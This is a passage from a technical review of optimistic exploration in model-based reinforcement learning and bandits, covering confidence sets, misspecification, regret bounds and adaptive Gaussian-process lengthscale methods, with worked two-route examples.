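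All three methods performed equally well after 50 episodes on two robot-arm tasks, reaching for a target and pushing an object, where the reward changed smoothly with distance. When Curi and colleagues changed the reaching task to give a reward only near the target, H-UCRL, the optimistic method, did better, especially with larger action penalties. It also learned faster on a simulated cheetah-running task, even with no penalty. Each result is an average of only five random seeds.

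Thompson sampling explores well in theory, and Curi and colleagues suspect that their ensembles of five networks caused its failure. One network's predictions may be optimistic for the start of a manoeuvre and another's for its end, but Thompson sampling has to follow a single network throughout. H-UCRL can choose a favourable outcome at every step, so it needs only the one-step predictions to be calibrated.

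### From imaginary controls to a bonus

H-UCRL adds an extra control for every dimension of the state, which makes planning harder in large systems. For a simulated humanoid with 21 controls and 67 state variables, the planner would have to choose 88 quantities at each step. SOMBRL, the 2025 method by Sukhija and colleagues, needs only the 21 real controls because it replaces the extra ones with a reward bonus, λσ.

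A version of the simulation lemma justifies the bonus. It bounds the difference between a policy's value under the best estimate and its true value by a multiple of the total σ along the policy's path. If λ is at least that multiple, every policy's value with the bonus is at least its true value. The optimism proof then holds without a search over models. For Gaussian processes, Sukhija and colleagues obtain regret of order Γ^(3/2)√N over N episodes, where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the system. For common choices of Gaussian process, Γ grows no faster than a power of a logarithm.

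In the experiments, however, λ was tuned, with an automatic procedure for the neural-network tests on simulated states and on images. Tuning may work well, but it doesn't guarantee that the bonus is large enough for the proof to apply.

They added the bonus to several existing learners, including DreamerV3, which trains its policy on trajectories simulated by a learned world model. On most tasks where the learner sees only images, the optimistic version matched the original. It did better at spinning an object with a simulated finger and at the Atari game Venture, where the original earned no reward. When they added action penalties to two of the control tasks, the original failed, as greedy planning had on the pendulum.

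They also tested the learners on a real radio-controlled car that had to drift into a parking position. The optimistic learner managed this within 20 real driving attempts. The greedy learner learned the task in only one of five training runs, and in the other four it settled on not moving from the starting position. In simulation, the two had performed about equally well when the reward gave constant feedback, but the greedy learner fell behind as rewards became rarer. The experiments thus support optimism mainly for tasks in which early attempts incur a penalty and earn no reward.

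### Optimism without a confidence set

Too much optimism can also harm learning. *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Pacchiano, Ball et al., 2020) splits regret into two parts. The first is the amount by which the optimistic prediction falls short of the best true value, which optimism reduces to zero or below. The second is the difference between that prediction and the policy's actual return, which grows with the model's error. In experiments with neural networks, the second part was much harder to control. A planner that picks the most favourable network in an ensemble can keep choosing the least accurate one, which makes much of the learner's experience useless or even harmful. When the planner was made less likely to exploit the weakest networks, the optimistic learner matched the best methods of the time.

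Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026) return to Kumar and Becker's idea in *Optimistic World Models*, without using ensembles. They train DreamerV3's world model on real data as usual, but add a second objective that makes simulated transitions more probable if they lead to better-than-expected rewards. The planner then learns inside a slightly optimistic model. With the added objective, training on one Atari game took 138 minutes instead of 115.

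The main result is on Atari100K, a benchmark of 26 games with about two hours of play per game. Each game's score is scaled so that random play gets 0% and a human reference player gets 100%. The optimistic version averaged 152.68%, compared with 97.45% for DreamerV3, over ten seeds.

Two games account for about 97% of that gain. In Up N Down the score rose from 219% to 817%, and in Krull from 629% to 1,425%. Over the other 24 games, the average rose from 70.2% to 72.0%. The Krull gain depends on a few exceptional runs, since the optimistic version's median run scored 7,215 points, against 8,955 for DreamerV3's. The optimistic version had the higher mean score in 14 games and the lower one in 11, and both versions scored zero in Freeway.

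Up N Down gives frequent rewards, so the large gain there is weak evidence of better exploration. Private Eye is a more relevant test because its rewards are rare. The mean score rose from 894 to 1,676, but the median was 100 for both versions, so at least half the runs of each found very little reward. After far more training (40 million samples), the optimistic version scored nearly twice as much as DreamerV3. It also did better on simulated control tasks with rare rewards.

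The theory doesn't yet cover this method. Kumar and Becker's guarantee requires the bias to fade relative to the accumulated evidence, but Mete and colleagues keep the bias's weight constant at 0.0001. They found that a weight of 0.1 performed badly. They leave a convergence proof for future work.

*Optimistic World Models* also contrasts its method with UCRL2, which looks for the most rewarding model within a fixed distance of the best estimate. The paper's method instead subtracts a penalty from each model's predicted reward, based on the model's distance from the best estimate, and sets no fixed limit on that distance. In principle, each penalty weight corresponds to some limit, but the method never computes it. The method therefore doesn't define the set of models that the learner still considers possible, or give a probability that the true model is among them. Its designers can measure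 whether the added optimism raises scores, but they can't tell from the method which errors it allows for.

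## What happens to an error that the set rules out?

The proof that optimism works assumes at two points that the true model p lies in the confidence set. Each one controls one of the two parts into which Pacchiano and colleagues split regret. For a single episode, with p⁺ and π⁺ as the optimistic model and plan and π⋆ as the truly best policy, the split is:

J(p,π⋆) − J(p,π⁺) = [J(p,π⋆) − J(p⁺,π⁺)] + [J(p⁺,π⁺) − J(p,π⁺)].

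The first bracket is the best true value minus the value the learner expects from its own plan. It is at most zero when p is in the set. When p is outside the set, the bracket can be positive because the planner never considered p. The learner can't measure this loss because it depends on a policy the learner may never have run.

The second bracket, the shortfall, still comes from errors along the path the learner took, because the simulation lemma holds for any two models. But the proof that the shortfall shrinks with experience also relies on p and p⁺ being at most 2β(n) apart, and that bound can fail when p is outside the set.

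An excluded under-valuing error can break the first step of the proof, and an excluded over-valuing error can break the second. The learner can at least observe that it earns less than it predicted.

Standard proofs show that the first step rarely fails, but they don't repair it when it does. *Online Learning* (2019) gives such a proof for UCB, the family of optimistic algorithms that includes UCB1. One way UCB can choose an inferior option is that the best option's interval misses its true mean, and the proof limits the probability of this.

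### The planner abandons an under-valued option

Suppose the designer of the two-route learner sets the radius at a third of its correct size, 0.453/√n instead of 1.358/√n. Route A still gives 0.5, and B gives 1 on 80% of trips. If the first trip on B fails, B's upper bound is 0.453. This is below A's 0.5, so the optimistic planner chooses A. B's interval never changes after that, so the learner never goes back to B.

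This happens in 20% of runs on the first trip alone. From then on, the learner loses 0.3 a day, or about 300 over 1,000 days. All of this loss is in the first bracket, which is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The second bracket is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the learner earns what it expects.

The learner can still abandon B after a successful first trip. If three failures follow, the average is 0.25 and the radius 0.226, which puts the upper bound at 0.476. All such sequences together lead the learner to abandon B in about 21% of runs. A greedy learner that stays with B when the estimates tie would abandon it in 25% of runs, so optimism with this radius is only slightly better than no optimism.

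Banihashem and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two options. They use an interval of radius √(η/n) and show that, for any fixed η, the chance of nearly always choosing the worse option is at least e^(−cη), where the constant c doesn't depend on η. Regret therefore grows in proportion to time. In their notation, narrowing the interval reduces η from 1.844 to 0.205. Hoeffding's inequality then gives an upper bound of 2exp(−2 × 0.205) = 1.33 on the chance that the interval misses. Because this is above 1, it guarantees nothing.

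They also show that for optimistic learners the chance actually falls exponentially as η rises. In the two-route example, tripling the radius multiplies η by nine and cuts the risk of abandoning B from about one in five to less than one in 300,000. No fixed η removes the risk completely, which is why UCB1's radius grows with the number of rounds.

The learner may keep trying an option even when the option's interval excludes its true value. If A gave only 0.4, the learner would return to B because B's upper bound of 0.453 would still be higher, even though B's interval excluded the true 0.8. More trips would then probably raise the estimate. An error that undervalues an option lasts only if it also puts the option's upper bound below the value of the alternative.

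### The planner returns to an over-valued option

Suppose instead that B is a bad route that succeeds on 20% of trips, and the learner uses the same narrow radius. If the first trip succeeds, the interval runs from 0.547 to 1. It again excludes the true rate, but this time the error sends the learner back to B. If the next three trips fail, which has a probability of about 51%, the interval becomes 0.024 to 0.476. The learner then switches to A, having lost 1.2 over four trips.

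After the first trip, the interval excluded the true value of 0.2, but the model class still included it, because B's average could be any number from 0 to 1. New data could therefore move the interval to include 0.2. Banihashem and colleagues observe that when each option has a separate average, as here, either the learner keeps choosing an option forever and its estimate of that option's average converges to the true value, or it eventually stops getting information about the option. So the learner can't overvalue an option forever if it keeps choosing it.

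The error can last if no model in the class fits what the learner sees. Suppose B gives a reward of 1 on 90% of dry days and 30% of wet days, and half of all days are wet. The learner can see the weather each morning, but each of its models has a single average reward for B, whatever the weather. Its estimate converges to 0.6, above A's 0.5, so it drives B every day. On wet days B averages 0.3 and A would average 0.5, so the learner loses an average of 0.2 per wet day. More trips would only make it more certain of the 0.6 estimate.

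The error doesn't show in the overall average, since the learner predicts 0.6 and receives 0.6. An engineer who separated the wet days from the dry ones would find it immediately. The earlier learner whose only candidate rates for B were 80% and 10% could also keep driving an overvalued route forever, but its error did show in the overall average.

Of the errors its set rules out, an optimistic planner therefore never visits only those that under-value an option by enough to take it out of contention. It does visit over-valued options, and what happens next depends on whether the class contains a model that fits the new data.

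### How the truth ends up outside the set

One cause is bad luck, since an interval that is correct at the 95% level may miss the truth in up to 5% of cases. Lowering δ makes such misses rarer and widens the interval only slowly, because the radius depends on δ only through √ln(2/δ). Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 cuts the permitted rate of misses a hundredfold and makes the radius 1.5 times as large, so the learner needs about 2.25 times as many trips to resolve the same gap.

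Designers also choose narrow intervals on purpose. *Empirical Bayes Regret Minimization* (2019) multiplies UCB1's radius by a factor γ and recommends tuning γ below 1, the value theory requires, because intervals designed by theory may ignore structure in the problem. The paper points out that tuning γ is equivalent to changing the probability that the intervals fail. It can also amount to assuming less noise. For example, γ = 1/2 suits rewards with a variance of 1/16, and a radius one third of UCB1's suits a variance of 1/36, or 0.028. When B pays on 80% of trips, its variance is 0.16, well above that.

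Taking this risk reduces the time spent on bad options. In the example above, the learner with the narrow radius could leave the bad route after four trips, whereas with the correct radius it needed 21 trips and lost 6.3, even when its estimate was exact. Over a short horizon, that saving may outweigh the risk of abandoning a good route. A radius can also be too small by accident, for instance when all the networks in an ensemble make the same wrong prediction.

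A missing feature can make the learner abandon an option as well as overuse it. Suppose B pays on 70% of dry days and 10% of wet days, so that it averages 0.4. With the correct radius, the learner gives up on B after about 185 trips and from then on loses 0.2 on every dry day. Its estimate of B's average is correct, so a larger sample would only confirm it.

The world can also change after the learner has collected its data. Suppose the learner has correctly given up on B after 21 trips averaging 0.2. A road crew then repairs B, and its average rises to 0.8. The interval was accurate when the learner computed it, but it now excludes B's true average. The learner doesn't discover this because it no longer takes B.

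If B gets worse instead, the learner finds out slowly. Suppose B averages 0.8 for 100 trips and then 0.2, and the learner pools all its data. At those average rates, B's upper bound takes 176 more trips to fall below 0.5, and the learner loses about 53 over those trips.

### A search that can miss the minimum forever

The best-known theorem about this kind of failure comes from a related field, the search for the minimum of a function that is slow to evaluate, such as the output of a long computer simulation. Expected improvement, a popular search rule, models the function as a Gaussian process. For each candidate point, it calculates how far the new value would fall below the lowest value found so far, counting zero if it wouldn't, averaged over the model's predictions. It then evaluates the function at the point with the highest average.

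Expected improvement resembles optimism in that uncertainty can raise a point's score. But it averages over all the functions possible under the model instead of acting on the most favourable member of a confidence set, so theorems about it don't apply directly to algorithms such as UCRL2.

Expected improvement works well when its assumptions are fixed and suitable. In *Convergence properties of the expected improvement algorithm*, Vazquez and Bect (2007) assume a known covariance function, which describes how strongly the objective function's values at different points are related. They prove that if the covariance isn't too smooth, the search eventually comes arbitrarily close to every point of its domain, and so finds the optimum. The proof covers every function in the covariance's reproducing-kernel Hilbert space, which contains the functions about as smooth as the model's own fitted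 curves. The result still holds if the designer estimates the covariance's parameters from a first batch of evaluations and then keeps them fixed.

In practice, designers usually re-estimate the parameters after every evaluation. Bull (2011), in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, proves that the search may then never converge. His Theorem 3 has these conditions:

- The search region is a closed and bounded set in d dimensions with a non-empty interior, and evaluations have no noise.
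- The covariance has finite smoothness ν and satisfies some regularity conditions. The widely used Matérn family, at finite smoothness, qualifies.
- The search chooses its first k points without using any information about the function.
- After n evaluations, the estimated variance is σ̂² = cₙR̂², where R̂ measures the roughness of the smoothest curve through the data. The factor cₙ is positive and shrinks faster than 1/ln n. Maximum likelihood uses cₙ = 1/n.
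- The estimated length-scales, which set how quickly the function can vary with distance, stay between fixed positive limits.

Now choose any limit R on the function's roughness, as measured by its norm in the Hilbert space, and any small probability ε. The theorem states that there is a function within that limit, and a fixed distance δ > 0, for which the best value the search ever finds stays at least δ above the true minimum with probability greater than 1 − ε. (This δ is a distance, not the failure probability used earlier.)

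Bull proves this by constructing such a function, starting with a smooth one that equals 0 over most of the region and rises to a plateau of height 1 in a small area that the first k points probably miss. The search has already found the value 0, and any evaluation on the plateau returns 1. As the estimated variance shrinks, the plateau looks less and less promising compared with unexplored parts of the flat region, so the search visits the plateau only finitely many times.

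The search will therefore probably leave some small patch of the plateau unevaluated. Bull adds a smooth, narrow dip inside that patch, with a bottom at −1. The search behaves exactly as before, because it never evaluates a point where the two functions differ. Its best value stays at 0, which is 1 above the minimum. Rescaling the function to meet the limit R changes the size of this gap but doesn't remove it.

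The dip is an under-valuing error in a search for low values, since the model predicts a poor result exactly where the best one is. The error comes from the variance estimate, not the model class, because Bull's function belongs to the right Hilbert space. At any point, the largest possible prediction error is proportional to the function's true roughness, which doesn't change, but under maximum likelihood σ̂ is at most R/√n after n evaluations. The true value could therefore be 10 of the model's standard deviations from its prediction after 100 evaluations, and 100 standard deviations away after 10,000 evaluations. A band with a fixed number of standard deviations would eventually be too narrow to contain the true value.

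Bull describes the function as a reasonable one to optimise, although a Gaussian process would produce its flat stretches with probability zero. He credits Locatelli (1997) with an earlier example for one prior, and offers two fixes. One sets cₙ to 1, so that the estimated variance no longer shrinks as n grows. The other evaluates a random point with a fixed probability at each step. Neither can reveal a spike before the search samples it, so, as Bull notes, any estimate of roughness must sometimes perform poorly.

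The search can also fail when its parameters are fixed. Yarotsky (2012), in *Examples of inconsistency in optimization by expected improvement*, studies the Gaussian covariance, a common choice that is smoother than Vazquez and Bect's proof allows. Under this covariance, values at infinitely many points in any short interval determine the function everywhere. The model's uncertainty can therefore vanish in regions that the search has never sampled.

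Yarotsky ran the search on the function −exp(−x²) between −1 and 1, starting at its minimum, x = 0. The next points were −0.63, 0.77, 0.23, −0.1 and 0.0036, and the tenth was about 8 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The search converges to its starting point and leaves most of the interval unexplored. If someone added a deeper, perfectly smooth dip in one of the gaps, the search would never find it. This failure comes from the model's assumptions, because the altered function is outside the class of extremely smooth functions that the model can represent.

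Yarotsky cautions that the proof covers only one dimension, and that real searches may stop long before this behaviour matters. His computation needed 300 decimal digits of precision. He suggests using rougher covariances such as the Matérn family, and notes that a search could restore convergence by occasionally evaluating points from a fixed sequence that fills the domain.

### What misspecification adds to regret

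For a learner that uses linear models, researchers often measure misspecification by a number ε such that some linear model is within ε of the true average reward for every action. In the results that *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) reviews, the best general bounds on regret after T rounds are of order

d√T + ε√d·T,

apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. The first term is the usual cost of learning. The second grows in proportion to time, and a lower bound shows that a term of order εT is unavoidable. With four features and ε = 0.05, and ignoring constants, the two terms are equal at 1,600 rounds. By 10,000 rounds the second term is 1,000 and the first only 400.

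Even this guarantee requires a change to LinUCB, the standard optimistic algorithm for linear models. *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (2023) reports that the first study of the problem, in 2017, found that LinUCB is not robust to large misspecification. *Improved Algorithms for Misspecified Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2021) describes a version for K rounds that adds a multiple of √K·ε to the radius. This is the natural size for the extra term because errors of ε at K points have squares that sum to Kε², whose square root is √K·ε.

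The wider set can contain a good approximation to the truth, but it stops shrinking. If the options have separate averages, the extra term adds at least about ε to each option's radius, even after K visits. The learner can't reliably distinguish options whose rewards differ by less than about ε, so it may keep choosing a slightly worse one forever.

Limiting the error for every action is also a strong requirement in a large environment. Li and Yang (2023), in *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, allow the model to be badly wrong in some states, provided its average error over the states and actions that policies reach is within a small limit ζ. The learner's plan may then not be optimistic in every state, but they show that enlarging the confidence set to include the best available approximation keeps the learner nearly optimistic on average along the path of the best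 policy. Their bound on regret over K episodes is of order √K + Kζ, multiplied by factors for the episode length and the complexity of the class. A large error therefore adds little to ζ if it occurs where policies seldom go, but it can add a lot if it hides a good option that is easy to reach.

Under the condition in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, unmodified LinUCB avoids the linear term, so its regret grows more slowly than time. The condition limits the model's error for each option, allowing larger errors for options that are further below the best one. The model can be considerably wrong about bad options but must be exactly right about the best one, so the learner can't under-value it.

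### When a wrong model still chooses well

A model can have large errors about every option and still rank the best one first. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) gives an example with two options whose true rewards are 20 and 3. The learner assumes the rewards are 3θ and θ for some unknown number θ. No value of θ fits both, since a reward of 20 for the first option requires θ to be about 6.7 and a reward of 3 for the second requires θ to be 3. A least-squares estimate always falls between these values, whatever mix of data the learner has collected. The estimate is therefore positive, which makes 3θ larger than θ, so the learner correctly chooses the first option.

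The same is true when the rewards are 20 and 18. The best-fitting model is then off by 8.5, more than four times the difference between the options, yet the learner loses nothing. Banerjee and Gopalan call a problem robust if the fitted model ranks the best option first for every possible mixture of data. They prove that, with noisy rewards, LinUCB's regret on such problems grows no faster than √T if small changes to the rewards would leave the problem robust. A greedy learner that explores at random with probability 1/√t in round t achieves the same rate. Both guarantees apply to the unmodified algorithms and do not depend on the size of the model's error.

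This doesn't contradict the linear lower bounds, which concern the worst problem at a given level of misspecification. But a designer can rarely confirm that a problem is robust. In the example, a problem is robust in favour of the first option exactly when both rewards are positive and the first is larger. The designer can't check this without already knowing which option is better.

If the two rewards are 18 and 20 instead, the model's error is 10.5, not much larger than before, but the learner now chooses the wrong option every time and loses 2 per round. Optimism doesn't help, because the first option's upper bound is three times the second's however wide the confidence set is. Data about the second option wouldn't help either, because its high reward would raise the estimate of θ, which would raise the first option's predicted reward three times as much as the second's.

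## Can a set that is too narrow be widened in time?

An optimistic learner that gives up on a good option because its fixed radius is too small never tries that option again. UCB1's radius grows with the day number t, so a neglected option's upper bound rises until the learner tries it again. Whether this helps depends on how long the learner has to wait.

### A bonus that grows with time

UCB1 scores an option by its average reward so far plus √(2 ln t / n), where n is the number of times the learner has tried it. In the two-route example, route A always gives 0.5 and route B gives 1 on 80% of trips. After n straight failures B's average is 0, so the learner goes back to B when

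√(2 ln t / n) > 0.5, which means t > e^(n/8).

This condition almost never causes a delay. The learner's first wait would come after 27 straight failures and would last only two days. The chance of that many straight failures is about 1 in 7 × 10¹⁸.

Suppose the designer cuts the bonus to a quarter to avoid trips on bad routes. The learner then goes back to B only when t > e^(2n), so the waits quickly become long. Each day on A loses 0.3.

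| Straight failures on B | Probability | Day of next trip on B | Loss by then | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 8 | 1.8 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 4% | 55 | 15.6 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 404 | 120 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.16% | 2,981 | 893 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 0.032% | 22,027 | 6,606 | 2.11 |

Each further failure is a fifth as likely as the one before, but it makes the wait about 7.4 (e²) times as long. The last column therefore keeps growing, by a factor that approaches 7.4/5 = 1.48. With the full bonus, each failure makes the wait only 1.13 times as long, so the product shrinks. The two effects balance when the bonus is about 28% of UCB1's.

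The table leads to a lower bound on regret. For a run of T days, let n be the smallest whole number with e^(2n) ≥ T. If every trip on B fails, the learner makes at most n of them in that time and loses 0.3 on each of the other days. So

expected regret ≥ 0.2^n × 0.3(T − n).

Because n is less than ½ ln T + 1, the probability 0.2^n is more than 0.2 × 0.2^(½ ln T), which equals 0.2 × T^(½ ln 0.2), or 0.2 × T^(−0.805). Multiplying by 0.3T gives a lower bound on expected regret of 0.06 × T^0.195, apart from a negligible correction for the n trips.

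Regret grows much more slowly this way than with a fixed radius, which makes it grow in proportion to T. Over a million days, runs of unbroken failure add only about 3.8 to expected regret. But this loss is concentrated in about one learner in 78,000, who loses 300,000.

### Noise larger than the design assumes

A designer can shrink the bonus without meaning to, by underestimating how noisy the rewards are. Fan and Glynn (2023) work out the consequences in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*. Their main example is KL-UCB, an optimistic rule that the designer tunes to one family of reward distributions. For Gaussian (bell-curve) rewards, its score is essentially

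average so far + σ√(2 ln t / n),

where σ² is the variance the designer assumes. Let σ₀² be the true variance.

The argument for the two routes carries over. Suppose the best option has a true mean of μ₁, its only rival has a mean of μ₂, and the first n plays of the best option average m, well below μ₂. The learner stays away until the score climbs back above μ₂, at about t = exp(n(μ₂ − m)² / 2σ²). The chance of such a low average is roughly exp(−n(μ₁ − m)² / 2σ₀²). Writing that chance in terms of t gives

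chance of staying away until t ≈ t^(−κ), with κ = (σ²/σ₀²) × ((μ₁ − m)/(μ₂ − m))².

If m is far below both means, the last factor is close to 1 and κ is close to σ²/σ₀². A very long absence is therefore most likely to result from a few extremely bad early rewards. Expected regret is roughly T times the probability that the absence lasts until T, so it grows roughly as T^(1 − σ²/σ₀²).

Fan and Glynn prove that this exponent is correct. If the true variance is 1.5 times the assumed one, expected regret grows at least about as fast as T^(1/3). This lower bound rises to T^(3/4) when the true variance is four times the assumed one, and to T^0.9 when it is ten times. Any underestimate of the variance makes regret grow as a power of T instead of logarithmically.

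Route B is less dangerous than a Gaussian option because no trip can give a reward below 0. The quarter-size bonus is equivalent to assuming a variance of 1/16, while B's true variance is 0.16. If the rewards were Gaussian with the same two variances, regret would grow like T^0.61.

Regret has a heavy tail even when the algorithm assumes the correct variance. Fan and Glynn show that if an algorithm achieves the lowest possible expected regret for Gaussian rewards, the chance that its regret exceeds x falls only about as fast as 1/x. Its expected regret is still logarithmic in T, but its expected squared regret grows at least roughly in proportion to T. With a tail this heavy, even slightly underestimating the noise can make expected regret grow faster than logarithmically.

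These large losses come from under-valuing the best option. The number of bad rewards that would keep the learner away from it for most of T rounds grows only with ln T, and the chance of getting them falls as a power of T. Over-valuing an inferior option for as long would take a number of unusually high rewards proportional to T, because the learner keeps collecting data on the option it plays, and the chance of that falls exponentially with T. Fan and Glynn also prove that, in runs with large regret, the learner's averages for the inferior options are almost certainly accurate.

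Their simulations used two Gaussian options with means of 0.1 and 0, an assumed variance of 1 and true variances from 1 to 4. They measured how often the learner spent at least 80% of its rounds on the worse option. On a logarithmic scale, this frequency converged to the predicted T^(−1/σ₀²), where T is the number of rounds and σ₀² is the true variance. Ignoring constant factors, the chance of such a run over 10,000 rounds is about 1 in 10,000 when the assumed variance is correct and 1 in 10 when the true variance is 4.

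A designer can get the variance right and still be wrong about how each reward depends on earlier ones. If bad trips come in streaks, a few of them are weaker evidence about the long-run average than the learner assumes. Fan and Glynn compare an option that succeeds on 80% of plays with a rival that succeeds on 70%. When plays are independent, the chance that the learner plays the rival more than x times falls like x^(−1.34), fast enough to keep expected regret logarithmic. If instead the better option succeeds 87.5% of the time after a success but only half the time after a failure, its overall rate is still 80%, but the exponent becomes −0.58 and expected regret grows like T^0.42. Their analysis assumes that an option's condition changes only when the learner plays it, so it doesn't cover roadworks that finish while the learner is on another road.

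### The price of a margin

Fan and Glynn widen the interval by multiplying the logarithm in the bonus by 1 + b. For Gaussian rewards, the interval becomes √(1 + b) times as wide. The chance of regret above x then falls at least as fast as x^(−(1+b)). Expected regret stays logarithmic as long as the true variance is at most 1 + b times the assumed variance.

In exchange, the learner tries every inferior option about 1 + b times as often. To guard against an assumed variance that is only a quarter of the true one, the designer sets b to 3. This doubles the width of the interval, and it quadruples regret if the assumed variance was right. Fan and Glynn prove that any learner with this lighter tail on every problem in the family must make at least 1 + b times the minimum number of inferior plays.

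The same remedy worked in simulation for Gaussian rewards that each depended on the one before. When each reward carried over 45% of the previous one's deviation from the mean, the learner needed about 2.9 times the usual exploration. Fan and Glynn proved a matching guarantee only for rewards that move among a finite number of values, under certain conditions on how they move.

The designer still needs some limit on how large the noise could be in order to choose b. A bonus that grows faster than the logarithm removes that requirement for independent Gaussian rewards. If (ln t)² replaces ln t in the quarter-size bonus for route B, the learner returns after n failures once t exceeds e^√(2n). After five failures, it returns on day 24 instead of day 22,027. The learner also takes more trips on bad routes, about nine times as many by day 10,000.

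### Why a larger radius can't add a missing model

Increasing the bonus lets the learner recover in these examples because its model class contains B's true average. A larger radius can only readmit models from that class, so the confidence set can never grow beyond it.

The learner in the earlier example, whose models ignore the weather, gives up on B, which gives a reward on 70% of dry days and 10% of wet ones. A growing bonus makes it try B again occasionally, in both wet and dry weather, and the results tend to confirm its estimate of 0.4. Even if the interval widened to cover 0 to 1, no model in it would recommend B on dry days and A on wet ones. The learner would still lose 0.2 on nearly every dry day by choosing A, and it would lose 0.4 each time the bonus made it try B on a wet day.

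Here the designer has to enlarge the class, for example by letting B's average depend on the weather. This is easiest to automate when the classes form a sequence in which each contains the one before, so that the learner can move through them step by step. Gaussian processes provide such a sequence.

### Letting the class grow

A Gaussian process with a long lengthscale describes smooth functions, and shortening the lengthscale also allows functions with narrow peaks. Bull proved that a search may never find the optimum if it re-estimates its settings from its own data.

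Wang and de Freitas (2014) give a simple example of this problem in *Theoretical Analysis of Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Gaussian Process Hyper-Parameters*. Their function on the interval from 0 to 1 has a broad hill of height 2 at 0.1 and a narrow peak of height 4 at 0.9. A standard search, which chose points by expected improvement and inferred the lengthscale from its data, had not found the peak after 60 evaluations and could find it only by chance.

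Their own method sets an upper limit on the lengthscale. When the search picks five points in a row where the model's uncertainty is already low, the method lowers the limit, for instance by half, which raises the uncertainty between sampled points again. The method found the peak, but the guarantee requires the designer to know a lower bound on the lengthscale in advance.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2019) removed that requirement in *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters*. They trace the failure to the standard model's assumption that a function varies at a similar rate everywhere. Under that assumption, a few points in a smooth region are enough to produce a confident estimate of a long lengthscale for the whole domain. In their example, the function is almost straight except for one bump that contains the maximum. The inferred lengthscales were too long even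 under a prior that favoured short ones, and the confidence band excluded the bump.

Their algorithm, A-GP-UCB, doesn't wait for the data to call for a larger class. It evaluates the point with the highest upper bound, as the standard optimistic algorithm GP-UCB does, but follows a schedule for the lengthscale θ and for the bound B on the function's roughness (its norm in the Hilbert space):

θₜ = θ₀ / g(t) and Bₜ = b(t) g(t)^d B₀.

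Here d is the number of dimensions, and g and b start at 1 and increase without limit. A function allowed by one lengthscale is also allowed by every shorter one. Its norm can be larger under a shorter lengthscale, but the factor g(t)^d makes up for this. So once the class contains the true function, it continues to contain it.

The bound on regret has one part for the time before that moment and one for the time after:

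regret after t rounds ≤ 2B·t₀ + √(C t βₜ Iₜ).

In this formula, B is the true norm bound, and t₀ is the round at which g and b have both grown enough for the class to contain the function. Before t₀, the intervals may exclude the function's true values, and the learner can lose as much as 2B per round. From t₀ on, the usual proof for GP-UCB applies. In the second term, C is a constant that depends on the noise, √βₜ is the intervals' radius in standard deviations, and Iₜ measures how much information the evaluations give about the function. The learner never finds out whether it has reached t₀, because t₀ depends on the true lengthscale and norm, which it doesn't know.

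If the initial lengthscale is ten times too long and the designer chooses g(t) = ln t, the first phase lasts about 22,000 rounds. A faster-growing g would end this phase sooner but increase the second term. For the Gaussian covariance, Berkenkamp and colleagues' bound grows by a factor of up to g^(3d/2), apart from the effect of b. When g reaches 10, this factor is about 32 in one dimension and a billion in six. If g and b grow too fast, the class expands faster than the data can narrow it, and the guarantee fails.

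In practice, the designer chooses a reference curve for cumulative regret, such as t^0.9. The algorithm enlarges the class and explores again whenever its estimate of its regret under the current settings drops below the curve. By choosing the curve, the designer decides in advance how much reward to give up in case the class is wrong.

In ten random starts on the function with the bump, a search that averaged over inferred lengthscales overestimated them by a factor of about two and stayed at a local optimum. A-GP-UCB found good points almost as quickly as a GP-UCB given the true settings, though its cumulative regret was higher. A variant of Wang and de Freitas's method without the lower bound also found good points, but it enlarged the class so fast that it never settled on them.

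In another test, the true norm was 4 and the initial bound on it was 0.25. GP-UCB failed to converge even with the correct lengthscale, while A-GP-UCB succeeded after starting with a lengthscale ten times too long. In a third test, which tuned four settings of a digit classifier, every method quickly found good values. A-GP-UCB's extra exploration brought no benefit there, as is usual when the original class is adequate.

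### Going back to longer lengthscales

A-GP-UCB never returns to a longer lengthscale, even if the shorter ones turn up nothing. *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Ziomek, Adachi and Osborne, 2024) corrects this with regret balancing. Its algorithm keeps a list of candidate lengthscales and adds shorter ones over time. Each candidate has an upper bound on the regret it should incur if its lengthscale is suitable, and in each round the algorithm uses the candidate whose bound is currently smallest. The bound grows faster for shorter lengthscales, so the algorithm uses them less often.

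All candidates share their data. If an occasional turn with a short lengthscale yields much better values, the algorithm drops any longer candidate whose results have fallen further behind than the algorithm's formula allows. Otherwise the longer candidates continue to take most of the turns.

Ziomek and colleagues compare each algorithm's regret bound with that of an ideal search that knows the best lengthscale, θ⋆. A-GP-UCB's bound is larger by a factor of order g(T)^d, and their own algorithm's by a factor of order d ln g(T). With six dimensions and g(T) = 10, these factors are a million and about 14. The comparison covers only growth over time, so it treats another factor in their full bound, (θ₀/θ⋆)^d, as a constant. In six dimensions, that constant is a million if the initial lengthscale, θ₀, was ten times too long. The bound also includes an initial phase in which no candidate lengthscale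 is short enough.

The experiments are encouraging. On two materials-design problems with four and five dimensions, searches that inferred the lengthscale from their data got stuck at inferior designs. A-GP-UCB did well on one problem and poorly on the other, while regret balancing did well on both. On a five-dimensional test function whose smoothness varies, regret balancing chose similar lengthscales under three very different schedules for g, whereas A-GP-UCB's results depended heavily on the schedule.

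The method uses one lengthscale for all directions and assumes that the designer knows the noise level. Ziomek and colleagues regard learning the lengthscale and the noise level together as an open problem, because large swings in the data could come from noise or from a rapidly varying function. The noise level matters because underestimating it can itself drive a learner away from the best option, as Fan and Glynn's results show.

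*Adaptive Prior Selection in Gaussian Process Bandits with Thompson Sampling* (2025) describes a further method, PE-GP-UCB. It is optimistic about both the prior and the option, choosing the pair with the highest upper bound. Each prior is a full set of starting assumptions about the function, and the regret bound covers any kind of setting in the prior, not only lengthscales. Like any method that chooses among priors, PE-GP-UCB can select only from those it is given.

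### The cost of covering everything

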